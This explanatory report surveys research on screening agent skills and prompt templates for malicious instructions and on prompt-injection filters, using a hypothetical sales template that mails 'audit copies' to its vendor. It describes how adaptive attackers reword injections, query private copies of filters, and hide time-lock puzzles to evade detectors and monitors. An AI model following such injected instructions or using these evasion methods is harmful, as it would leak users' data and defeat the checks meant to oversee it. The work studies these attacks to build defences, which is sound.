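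Wu, Li and Liu tested the system on 44 malicious skills from real registries and 410 harmless ones. They reported F1, which equals 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), so it is low if either is low. The system caught 28 malicious skills, missed 16 and raised 10 false alarms, which gives a detection rate of 64%, a precision of 74% and an F1 of 0.68. Without the comparison, the same language model caught 14 and raised 2 false alarms, which gives a detection rate of 32%, a precision of 88% and an F1 of 0.47. A rule-based scanner had an F1 of 0.26. The system's F1 was 0.98 on two sets of synthetic attacks, so results on synthetic attacks are a poor guide to performance on real ones.

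An undeclared capability is weak evidence of malice by itself. When Wu and colleagues applied the comparison to 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry, 80.0% had at least one mismatch. Their classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to oversight by the developer. But it classed 96% of undeclared attempts to control the agent as adversarial. These figures are automated estimates that nobody has checked at that scale.

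For the sales template, the comparison would catch a vendor who promises only a summary and then sends mail. The vendor could avoid this by changing the description to "Summarises a customer account and files an audit copy", which is also what an honest vendor would write. The comparison would also miss the audit line if the template already mailed the summary to the salesperson, because a second recipient adds no new capability. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system records what type of data leaves and by what means, but not its destination, which matters most for the audit line.

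Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, make a similar comparison with small models that a company can run on its own machines. The model first reads the skill's main file and lists the capabilities the skill's purpose would require, then compares any suspicious operations with that list. For example, network access is normal in a skill that deploys software but odd in one that formats documents. This method did better than asking the same model directly in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Its best F1 was 0.966 on one benchmark and 0.905 on another, but 0.807 on a set of malicious skills from real registries. The benchmarks contain different harmless skills from those Wu and colleagues used, so the scores can't establish which system is better. Both systems rely on a description of the skill's purpose written by the skill's author, who may be the attacker.

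Length also makes filtering harder, since a harmful line can get lost among pages of ordinary ones. Locate-and-Judge, the detector described in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, uses a very small model to pick out the five passages that draw the most attention, then has a larger auto-rater score only those. Attention works for ranking passages within one skill, even though it could not separate good skills from bad. Human reviewers confirmed 131 malicious skills among those flagged in the paper's scan of three live marketplaces. Locate-and-Judge had caught 109 of them and the same auto-rater had caught 81 when it read every skill in full, but the number of attacks that both methods missed is unknown.

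The 82 disguised skills among the 131 mostly did things that few companies would permit. Of these, 35 mainly stole credentials, 34 installed malware, and only two were mainly prompt injections. Yet the wording of a disguised skill could be quite ordinary. One skill offered to prepare software for release and uploaded every password file in the project to "team shared storage". In another, for stock analysis, a single line of configuration sent all its traffic through an outside server. Many companies use a similar line to route traffic through their own server.

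### Six detectors compared

In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six skill detectors, four of which public registries already use. They used 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. (The abstract gives a total of 1,147, but the counts add up to 1,477.) Two detectors use only rules, two use only a language model, and two can run with rules alone or with a model added. The researchers tested each model-based version with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4, and ranges in the table show results across all three.

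| Detector | Method | Malicious skills caught (%) | Harmless skills flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | Rules | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1 | 50.4 |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Rules | 36.1 | 12.0 |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Rules and model | 88.1–95.1 | 16.6–17.8 |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Rules | 52.0 | 17.3 |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Rules and model | 68.7–94.2 | 7.0–22.2 |
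| skill-vetter | Model | 92.4–94.6 | 6.3–30.8 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Model | 79.8–87.5 | 7.3–13.6 |

The best detector overall was skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. With GPT-5.4, the same detector caught slightly more attacks but flagged 30.8% of harmless skills. Adding a model helped most with attacks written in plain language. On one dataset of such attacks, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% with rules alone and 96.8% with Qwen3.6.

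Six in ten test skills were malicious, a far higher share than in a real registry. Yang and colleagues also collected the published scan results for about 84,000 skills on ClawHub. SkillSpector had advised against installing 45.8% of them. Audits of skill registries have confirmed well under 1% of listings as malicious, so nearly all of these warnings are probably about skills that are harmless or carelessly written. Users who get warnings about almost half of all skills will soon learn to ignore them.

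The researchers then examined why the detectors went wrong. For each malicious skill that got through, they checked whether any of the detector's findings had identified the payload, meaning the harmful code or instruction. Their counts for the rule-based versions add up to 1,912 misses, and in 84% of these no finding had identified the payload. The model-based versions had 1,197 misses. In 78% of those, the detector had identified the payload at some stage and then rated it as minor or dismissed it. (A skill counts once for every detector and model that missed it, and the totals leave out mislabelled skills and files that a detector could not read.)

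Some dismissals resulted from treating prompts as if they were programs. In 92 cases, skill-vetter detected the malicious instructions but let the skill pass because its files contained no code to carry them out. AI-Infra-Guard detected a prompt injection in a server-monitoring skill but dismissed it because a skill's main file counts as trusted instructions. Agents also trust that file, but a filter that does so would let through any malicious instructions written there. Other dismissals are easier to defend, such as when AI-Infra-Guard detected instructions to bias company valuations but classed them as a compliance problem outside its scope.

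False alarms often came from the same failure to consider purpose. Of the findings behind false alarms, the largest group (36%) concerned access to credentials or local files. One detector blocked a skill for making phone calls because it sent an access key to the service that had issued the key, which is how a program normally logs in. Others flagged an instruction to start the next phase of a task without asking the user, misclassifying it as an attempt to get around permission checks.

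Stricter settings would not solve this. One skillscan-security rule, which checks for undeclared network access, flagged 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of harmless ones. A registry that blocked every flagged skill would lose nearly a third of its legitimate skills and still let through just over half of the malicious ones.

Better criteria helped more. Yang and colleagues instructed skill-vetter not to dismiss an attack just because no code was present, and not to treat a sensitive operation as an attack if the skill's purpose explained it. On 300 new skills, half of them malicious, this cut the average number of false alarms with GPT-5.4 from 66 to 9 and misses from 11 to 6. On a benchmark the researchers had not used before, which has 154 malicious skills, misses fell from 103 to 65 with DeepSeek-V4 but rose from 109 to 114 with Qwen3.6. Rewriting a filter's criteria can therefore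 correct many of its errors, but the result depends heavily on the model.

### Skills that divide human reviewers

Measuring a filter's error rate requires correct labels, and experts often disagree about which skills are malicious. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious in their audit of two registries. They agreed that 95 were malicious, classed 34 as harmless and left the remaining 28 in between, either because they could not determine the author's intent or because the skill was dangerous without being malicious. Liu and colleagues had labelled the skills carefully, running them and requiring two researchers to agree on each, but Yang and colleagues used a narrower definition, which required evidence that the author meant to compromise the user.

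The test excluded the in-between skills because the detectors have no separate category for them. This makes the scores easier to interpret but removes the cases most like the audit line, where the action is clear but the intent is uncertain.

The reported precision of Locate-and-Judge has a similar gap. Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and classed 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive security tools that might have legitimate uses, and 27 as false alarms. The other 121 remained in dispute. The 83% precision figure counts only the malicious skills and the false alarms. If the security tools count as false alarms, precision is between 36% and 70%, depending on how many of the disputed skills were malicious. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* acknowledges that a stricter or more lenient reviewer would have arrived at a different number.

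Detectors are also inconsistent on such material. Yang and colleagues ran the model-based detectors three times with Qwen3.6 and unchanged settings. AI-Infra-Guard gave differing verdicts on 64.3% of the skills they had relabelled from the audit, skill-vetter on 33.3% and Cisco's scanner on 16.3%. Overall F1 scores moved much less, because the changes largely cancelled out. But a company checking a single template could get a different verdict by running the check again.

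### What the text can settle

A filter can identify a malicious instruction from its text alone when no organisation would authorise the action. In one Skill-Inject example, a Python skill encrypts the user's files, deletes the originals and sends the passwords to a stranger. In another, an email skill sends every contact a link disguised as a file download after each task. A good auto-rater can catch most instructions like these if it reads the whole text and its criteria cover instructions as well as code. An instruction to hide something from the user is a weaker sign of malice, since legitimate templates also tell models to leave out their intermediate steps.

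Other instructions are harmful only when they don't fit the prompt's purpose. An instruction to export the full customer database makes sense in a backup template but not in one for summarising an account. To catch the mismatch, a filter needs a reliable statement of what the template is for and what access it needs. A filter that relies on the vendor's own description will catch a careless attacker, but a careful one will write a description that fits the instruction. The company using the template therefore has to decide for itself what the template may do.

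To classify the audit line, the filter needs information about what the company has agreed to. If the company keeps a list of approved recipients, a few lines of code can check the address in the mail tool's call against it, without a classifier having to interpret the vendor's wording. The Skill-Inject results suggest that this would be more dependable than describing the policy to a model and relying on the model to apply it.

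In some cases, even a reader who had the template, the contract and the list couldn't tell whether an instruction was malicious. The contract may allow audit copies, and the vendor may then use them to find sales leads for another customer. The prompt would be the same if the vendor used the copies only for audits. A template may also tell the assistant to follow the guidance on a web page, which the vendor can rewrite after the review.

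Biased advice is even harder for a filter to detect. Suppose the template tells the assistant to describe any customer without the vendor's premium support plan as likely to leave. The vendor may have learned this from years of sales data, or may just want to sell support plans. The instruction and the assistant's behaviour would be the same in either case. Telling the two apart would require figures on which customers left, and the vendor may never have collected them.

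## Does a filter hold against an attacker who adapts to it?

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from tests on a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the filter. If a filter blocks the vendor's line about audit copies, the vendor can keep rewording it and needs only one version to get through.

A fixed test set measures a filter against attackers who choose their wording in advance and give up after one failure. Some real attackers behave this way, but the persistent ones can do the most damage.

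### What repeated tries do to a small chance

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li used a language model to attack other models in 21 scenarios. The attacking model could see each reply and change its approach before its next turn. It succeeded on its first turn only 0% to 1% of the time, so a test that stopped there would have made the defending models look almost perfect.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

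1 − 0.99^*n*

Over 250 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.081, or about 92%. It first exceeds 50% on the 69th try. The table gives this chance, in percent, for this attacker and for two others with a smaller chance of success per try.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 250 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 | 91.9 | over 99.9 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 22.1 | 63.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

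The filter and the model together would have to stop all but about one in 2,400 attempts to limit an attacker with 250 tries to a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Researchers would need many thousands of test attacks to measure a rate that low.

The 92% figure is calculated as if tries were independent, which real tries are not, so it could be too high or too low. If a filter blocks one version of a text for a good reason, it will probably block a close paraphrase for the same reason, so 250 similar versions give an attacker far less chance of success than 250 independent tries. But an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance with each new try. The figure illustrates how quickly small chances add up and is not a forecast for any particular filter.

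At two hundred summaries a day, the vendor of the sales template could make 250 tries in less than two days, because its server can word each prompt slightly differently. The vendor would also learn which wordings worked, because it receives the audit copy only when one does.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

The best-known test of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026). The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 published defences, using whatever method they thought most likely to work against each.

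Four of the twelve defences were filters. Three added wording to the prompt, such as repeating the user's request after any outside data. Three trained the model on examples of attacks, and two used a hidden test that an injected instruction would disturb. Two of the twelve defences were designed for jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to misuse the model, so those results matter less here.

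The researchers used four kinds of search. Gradient methods use a model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to a text would help the attacker. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that score well. In evolutionary search, a language model revises earlier attempts, and the program keeps the most promising ones for the next round. In the fourth method, people write the attacks themselves. All four repeat a cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, selecting the best attempts and using them to improve the next.

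The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses, although the developers of most had reported success rates near zero. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate was 2% in its developers' test and 96% under these attacks.

To attack the filters, Nasr and colleagues used evolutionary search on 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal from AgentDojo, with up to 800 queries for each pair. The table shows the results, in percent, for two of the models the filters protected. The "fixed" columns give the success rate of one standard attack text from AgentDojo.

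| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive | User tasks completed (Gemini / GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74.2 / 72.2 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39.2 / 42.3 |
| Prompt Guard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72.2 / 77.3 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 58.8 / 60.8 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39.2 / 53.6 |

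The results for GPT-5 Mini show how misleading a fixed test can be. The standard attack never worked on this model, even with no filter, so a company that ran only that test might have concluded that it didn't need one. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases, both without a filter and with Prompt Guard. It succeeded in 81% with Protect AI, but this doesn't mean that the filter helped the attacker. The researchers left out some goals that were unachievable with that filter, so the 81% covers a different set of cases.

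PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it in place Gemini completed barely half as many user tasks as it did without a filter. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still resist the attacks if a company adjusted it to an acceptable false-positive rate. They also write that all the filters substantially reduced the agent's usefulness, but in their own figures Prompt Guard hardly reduced it.

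The search rarely needed its full budget. When it succeeded against a filter, the median was 21 to 46 queries for Gemini and 45 to 82 for GPT-5 Mini. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The researchers think several fresh starts would work better than one long run, because results varied a lot from run to run.

The attacker had an unusual advantage because the search received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, which a company would not normally show to outsiders. But three of the four filters can be downloaded, so an attacker who guesses which one a company uses can get the scores from a private copy. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

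Many of the texts that got through were not obviously harmful and contained no clear attempt to override the user. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a filter without more context could not flag them unless it also flagged harmless text far more often. An adaptive attacker can so move towards instructions that are hardest to judge from wording alone, such as a request for a copy "for audit".

### The human attackers

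More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They knew the attacker's goal and could watch the agent's actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was in place. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that automated search had also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the humans because it sets many people against a single run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. A typical participant may well be a weaker attacker than the program, but a company on the internet has to defend against many attackers.

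In the challenge with Prompt Guard and GPT-5 Mini, 1.0% of submissions succeeded at the model's low reasoning setting and 1.3% at the medium one, close to the 1% in the arithmetic above. These would be good results in a one-shot test, but people still got through. With Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same filter, 23.8% of submissions succeeded. Nasr and colleagues also report 0.0% for GPT-5 behind the Protect AI filter, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that competitors beat every challenge, unless the successes were too rare to show after rounding.

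### A cheaper attacker and a vaguer request

An attacker can adapt to a filter without seeing its score. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of nine defences on five models with a program called AutoDojo, which has a language model revise an existing attack a small number of times. The only feedback is whether the last version worked, which a hostile vendor would also learn from its own mailbox.

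This attack succeeded much more often than fixed texts against nearly all the defences. One filter had reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks to 0%, but AutoDojo succeeded 28% of the time against it. The researchers sorted the tasks by how precisely the user had described them, and the success rate varied widely between the groups. Some users named both the action and its details, such as a payment of a stated sum to a stated account. Others named the action and left the details to a document. The vaguest requests only told the agent to do whatever the document said, and for these AutoDojo's success rate against the same filter was 64%.

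The researchers consider this a structural limit on filters and on defences that reword the prompt. When the user lets a document decide what the agent does, an attacker's request can look like the content the user asked the agent to act on, so there may be no out-of-place command to detect. The researchers don't claim that the limit applies to every defence. Defences that restrict what the agent may do kept some protection, but they need a clear statement of what the user intended.

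A user who runs a prompt template is close to the vaguest category, since the vendor's text determines what the assistant does. The researchers planted their attacks in data and did not test templates, but a filter that performs poorly when a user delegates the action to a document would probably do no better with a template.

### A detector inside the model

Some filters examine a model's internal activity instead of the text. These might seem harder to fool, since rewording a sentence doesn't necessarily change how the model processes it. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model that most influences whether it obeys an injection. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers, this was layer 24. They then trained a simple classifier on that layer's activity.

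The classifier did very well on fixed tests. The researchers wrote 100 harmless questions using vocabulary typical of attacks, and the classifier rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random question 99.3% of the time, compared with 70.9% for a text classifier from Protect AI. It also caught every attack the researchers disguised in five simple ways, such as replacing letters with digits. A classifier on the first layer caught only 13.3% of the attacks with replaced letters.

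Wen and colleagues then ran an attack designed to lower their detector's score, with full access to the model's internals. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detection rate fell from 1.00 to 0.48, and the model still obeyed the injected instructions. The detector's resistance to five known disguises was therefore little evidence that it would resist an attacker targeting it. The altered texts lowered the Protect AI classifier's detection rate only from 0.625 to 0.600. Wen and colleagues recommend using their detector as an additional signal and advise against relying on it alone.

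### How many tries would a real attacker get?

Few criminals have full access to a company's model and filter, or a large computing budget for a single target. The AutoDojo researchers call such an attacker "largely theoretical" and cite *The Attacker Moves Second* as an example. That description fits the attack on the internal detector better than the attacks on filters by Nasr and colleagues, which used scores and replies but not the filters' internals and usually succeeded within a hundred queries. Attackers have also begun to adapt in practice. Some real malware now contains text aimed at scanners that rely on language models.

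A company can limit the number of tries. If it allows only ten, the attacker with a 1% chance per try succeeds 9.6% of the time instead of 92%. But the company then has to distinguish an attacker's failed tries from false alarms. Suppose it disconnects any server after ten flagged prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate and two hundred requests a day, an honest vendor would reach that limit in about five days if its false alarms were independent. A patient attacker could also stay under the limit by testing versions on a copy of the filter and sending the company only the best one.

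A company can also help protect its filter by hiding the filter's score, giving the same reply whether the filter or the model refused, and not revealing which product it uses. The weak effect on the Protect AI classifier suggests that an attack tuned to one detector may not work on another. Secrecy has limits, though, since the competitors beat the defences without knowing anything about them. Security engineers normally test a system as if the attacker knows its design, because designs leak and are hard to replace afterwards.

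### PIPETTE and the value of varied attacks

The most encouraging result comes from a method that changes the agent instead of adding a filter. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to resist injections generated by another model. Developers often do this, but the researchers found that a larger collection of successful attacks can produce a weaker defence.

He and colleagues compared two existing attack programs on Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. After the model was retrained on PISmith's collection, the most effective of three unfamiliar attacks still succeeded in 19 of 40 cases, compared with 11 after retraining on RL-Hammer's. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* notes that the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups tested. The researchers attribute it partly to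 repetition. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it with different wording, so thousands of examples may teach the model to resist only a few tricks.

PIPETTE therefore gives its attack program an extra reward for new techniques:

reward for novelty = *s* × (1 − *e*)

Here *s* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and *e* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well techniques already in the collection account for the attack. A reworded copy of a known trick earns almost nothing because its *e* is near 1, and an attack that fails earns nothing, however original it is, because its *s* is 0.

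The second stage trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves the user's own request. An agent trained only on success or failure can learn to abandon the task whenever something looks suspicious, so PIPETTE also scores each token the agent writes. It rewards tokens that would be more likely if the agent had been told to ignore the injection than if it had been told to obey it.

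He and colleagues then ran two adaptive searches, each with around 250 tries, on 40 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They chose these pairs because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The stronger search's success rate fell after PIPETTE training from 17.5% to 2.5% on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B, and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. The trained models completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before, or slightly more.

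The 10% is four cases out of 40, and the attackers were fairly weak. Both searches used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the attacks, and nobody tailored its instructions to PIPETTE. The same searches succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases against an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, while Nasr and colleagues, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 queries, reached 96% against the 70-billion-parameter version. The tasks differ, and a small model may follow an attacker's instructions but fail to complete the task. Still, the gap is wide enough that a stronger attacker could plausibly do much better against PIPETTE, and He and colleagues say that a larger budget might also help.

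PIPETTE also assumes that the attacker controls only the data the agent reads. An agent trained to check everything against the user's request would probably not flag the audit line, because that line arrives as part of the request. It might even follow the template's instructions over contradictory text in a customer's record.

### Does theory set a limit?

Tests can show that particular filters fail, but they cannot show that every filter must fail. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to address this broader question. It considers a filter that screens prompts before they reach a powerful model that nobody fully trusts. The filter's developers can try prompts on the model but cannot examine its internals.

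Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. In the best-known design, the solver takes a number *x*, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number *N*, and repeats this *t* times to reach

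*x*^(2^*t*) mod *N*

Each step in solving the puzzle needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows the two prime factors of *N* and can use them as a shortcut. Ball and colleagues show that an attacker can hide such a puzzle in a harmless-looking prompt by choosing among many possible wordings, which requires that harmless prompts vary. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction inside, but a much faster filter doesn't, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

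The theorem depends on the existence of time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers consider plausible but have not proved, and on the difference in speed between the filter and the model. Ball and colleagues think that difference is realistic, because a company with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter in place of the model.

The theorem's most important limitation is that it holds for *some* model, not every model. The researchers construct one that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses before. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, through a flaw that had seemed like a theoretical curiosity. This is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show that an ordinary commercial model would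 look for hidden puzzles and solve them.

A slower, more capable filter does not always stop the attack. Two further theorems apply to any prompt filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, the attacker encrypts the instruction with the model's public key. Both require a model that someone has built to cooperate with attackers. Another theorem, about filters on a model's output, holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but it uses a definition of harm that neither can compute.

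Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, use the theory of computation to argue that there are limits to what they call semantic censorship, in which a filter permits or blocks a text according to its meaning. Prompts can contain programs, and by Rice's theorem no method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A filter therefore cannot correctly judge every prompt that contains a program. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this does not strictly apply to real systems, where inputs and memory are finite, but the finite problem is still hard, as malware analysts know.

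They also give a proof that does hold for texts of limited length, but it covers only outputs. Suppose a filter permits some outputs and forbids others, and the user can ask the model to write in a reversible code that the filter doesn't know. Some code turns a forbidden text into a permitted one. A user with the key could then recover the forbidden text, so a filter that judges by meaning would have to block the permitted text too. The same argument applies to every permitted text, so the filter must block everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can apply any such code accurately, which models often fail to do without a tool for running programs.

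### A short template in plain English

A company that checks a one-page template is in a better position than either paper assumes. The vendor writes the template but normally has no control over the model, so the company has no reason to expect the model to search the wording for hidden puzzles. Speed also matters less, because the company can check a fixed template before anyone uses it, with a model as capable as the one that will run it.

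The company can also make filtering easier by rejecting templates that contain program code, encoded passages or links, and by asking the vendor to rewrite any sentence that a reviewer doesn't understand. Glukhov and colleagues mention a stricter version, in which the model accepts only inputs from an approved set, and note that it makes a general assistant much less useful. A company that needs only a dozen sales templates gives up less. Their argument about coded outputs is also somewhat weaker here, because a template that made the assistant disguise a customer's record would have to include instructions for doing so, which a reviewer could read.

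None of this means that a filter can judge the template correctly. The theorems leave open whether a good filter for short, plain texts exists. The audit line is already short and plain, but it is hard to judge without the contract, and more computing time would not help. A template can also bring unrestricted text back in when an application fills its blanks with customer records or when the assistant reads a document the template mentions. With MCP, the company may not have a fixed page to check.

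## What is an imperfect filter still good for?

A company can have good reasons to run a filter even if it expects a determined attacker to get past it, because many attackers only copy a published attack and try it on many targets. A filter trained on that attack will usually stop the copies.

Filters are also fast and easy to add. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) timed the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 at an average of 44 milliseconds per text, compared with 3.9 seconds for an auto-rater using GPT-5.5 over the internet. A company can put a classifier like this in front of a rented model it can't retrain, and can replace the classifier without changing anything else.

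A filter also gives defenders a quick way to respond to new attacks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google's staff reproduce each new attack, generate variants of it, retrain their classifiers on some and test on the rest. If retraining would be too slow, they add a rule, which takes only a configuration change.

Attackers who do adapt have to work harder. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. The extension's original safeguards only reduced this to 7.6%, but an improved set, with better classifiers, reduced it to 1.4%. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 on average to succeed, instead of 12 or 13. Persistent attackers can still succeed, however.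 VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, the chance of a breach by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Each failed attempt is also a chance to notice the attacker. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine their attacks. Microsoft sends alerts from its classifier, Prompt Shields, to the console where security teams investigate other incidents. Suppose the vendor of the sales template tries twenty versions of the audit line, and the filter has a one-in-five chance of catching each. If those chances are independent, the filter has about a 99% chance of flagging at least one version. An alert could lead the company to examine a server it had trusted for months, if somebody notices it among the false alarms. But a vendor that first tests its wording on a copy of the filter may never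 trigger an alert.

Attacks that a filter misses can be about as likely to work as those it catches. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) ran hidden injections through two target models to see which would work. For two widely used detectors, 39% to 44% of the missed attacks succeeded, compared with 37% to 46% of the caught ones. A filter that catches half of all attacks should therefore prevent roughly half of the successful ones.

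### The comparison with spam

Email providers have used imperfect filters for decades, and most people now find spam a minor annoyance. Prompt filtering resembles spam filtering in that attackers change their wording and defenders retrain on what they missed. But a spam filter can be useful despite its mistakes because each message matters so little. A spammer earns almost nothing per message and needs huge numbers to arrive, so a filter that blocks 99% of them can make spamming unprofitable, and recipients can delete the rest.

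An injected instruction to an agent may need to get past the filter only once. If the agent can read the whole customer database, a single missed prompt could make it send the data to a stranger.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some callers to deceive the worker, so it limits how much money the worker can give away. Training the worker to recognise lies reduces the number of bad refunds, and the limit caps the loss when that training fails. A filter similarly reduces the number of successful injections, but a company needs a separate control to limit the damage from the ones it misses.

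### Two filters in a row

Companies often hope that adding a second filter will make up for the first one's misses. Two filters that each miss 20% of attacks will together miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss exactly the same attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the filters have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and check the same text, the share that both miss is

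*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two filters' misses, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With two miss rates of 20%, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 12%. The second filter still helps, but much less than it would if the errors were independent, which would give a joint miss rate of 4%.

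Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this correlation on 1,119 proposed agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Some of the filters were auto-raters, and one was a set of 174 rules that searched the text of each action for patterns. Two auto-raters that each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. On their own, the rules missed 13.4%, more than either auto-rater, but the rules and one auto-rater together missed only 1.3%, about as expected if their errors were independent.

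Yang also converts such results into an equivalent number of independent filters:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two auto-raters above are worth about 1.3 independent filters, and the rules plus one auto-rater are worth about 2.1. Across all the pairs and both ways of counting misses, the range was 1.2 to 1.6 for two auto-raters and 1.8 to 2.1 for the rules plus an auto-rater. Harder cases explain some of the overlap between auto-raters, but Yang's estimates of how much range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

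A filter's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that groups of three auto-raters had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions by itself, yet caught two or three that each group of three had let through. (These figures count a request for human review as a miss.)

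The rules probably did better in this test than they would on new cases, because their developers had tuned or patched them using most of the test cases. On a separate set, the rules missed 52.9%. Yang also tested actions rather than prompts, and didn't include an adaptive attacker.

Less is known about how the errors of prompt filters overlap. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) compared several injection detectors on the same texts and found that their errors clustered in similar places but were not identical. One category of hidden attacks had the most misses. Liu's finding that different classifiers lead on different benchmarks also suggests that some combinations would help. But false alarms add up too, so two filters that each flag 1% of harmless texts will together flag between 1% and 2%.

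Different text filters could make almost all the same errors on the vendor's audit line, because none of them has access to the contract. Checking the recipient against the company's own list would therefore be a better second layer than another text filter.

### Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer

A filter can also allow texts it scores as clearly safe, block those it scores as clearly malicious, and defer the rest to a slower reviewer. Lan and colleagues tested this arrangement with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, though a person seems well suited to the job.

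They tried three filters for the first stage: two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, and Jev, a commercial model trained to give probabilities that software can act on. After fixing the settings on separate data, they ran 47,611 texts through each filter, 41,981 of them attacks. They then increased the share of texts sent to the reviewer, starting with those whose scores were most uncertain, until the whole system missed no more than 1% of attacks.

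All three filters had to defer about 92% of the texts to reach that target. Even then, the system wrongly flagged 41% to 46% of the harmless texts. Texts took almost four seconds on average, so the company would lose most of the speed advantage of a small classifier.

Deferral worked badly because the filters scored many of the attacks they missed as clearly safe. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave its missed attacks an average score of 0.011, so they looked safer than many harmless texts and reached the reviewer late. Lan and colleagues tried calibration, which adjusts scores to better match how often texts are really attacks. This raised the average score of the missed attacks to 0.287 but kept the texts in the same order of uncertainty, so the share that needed review didn't change.

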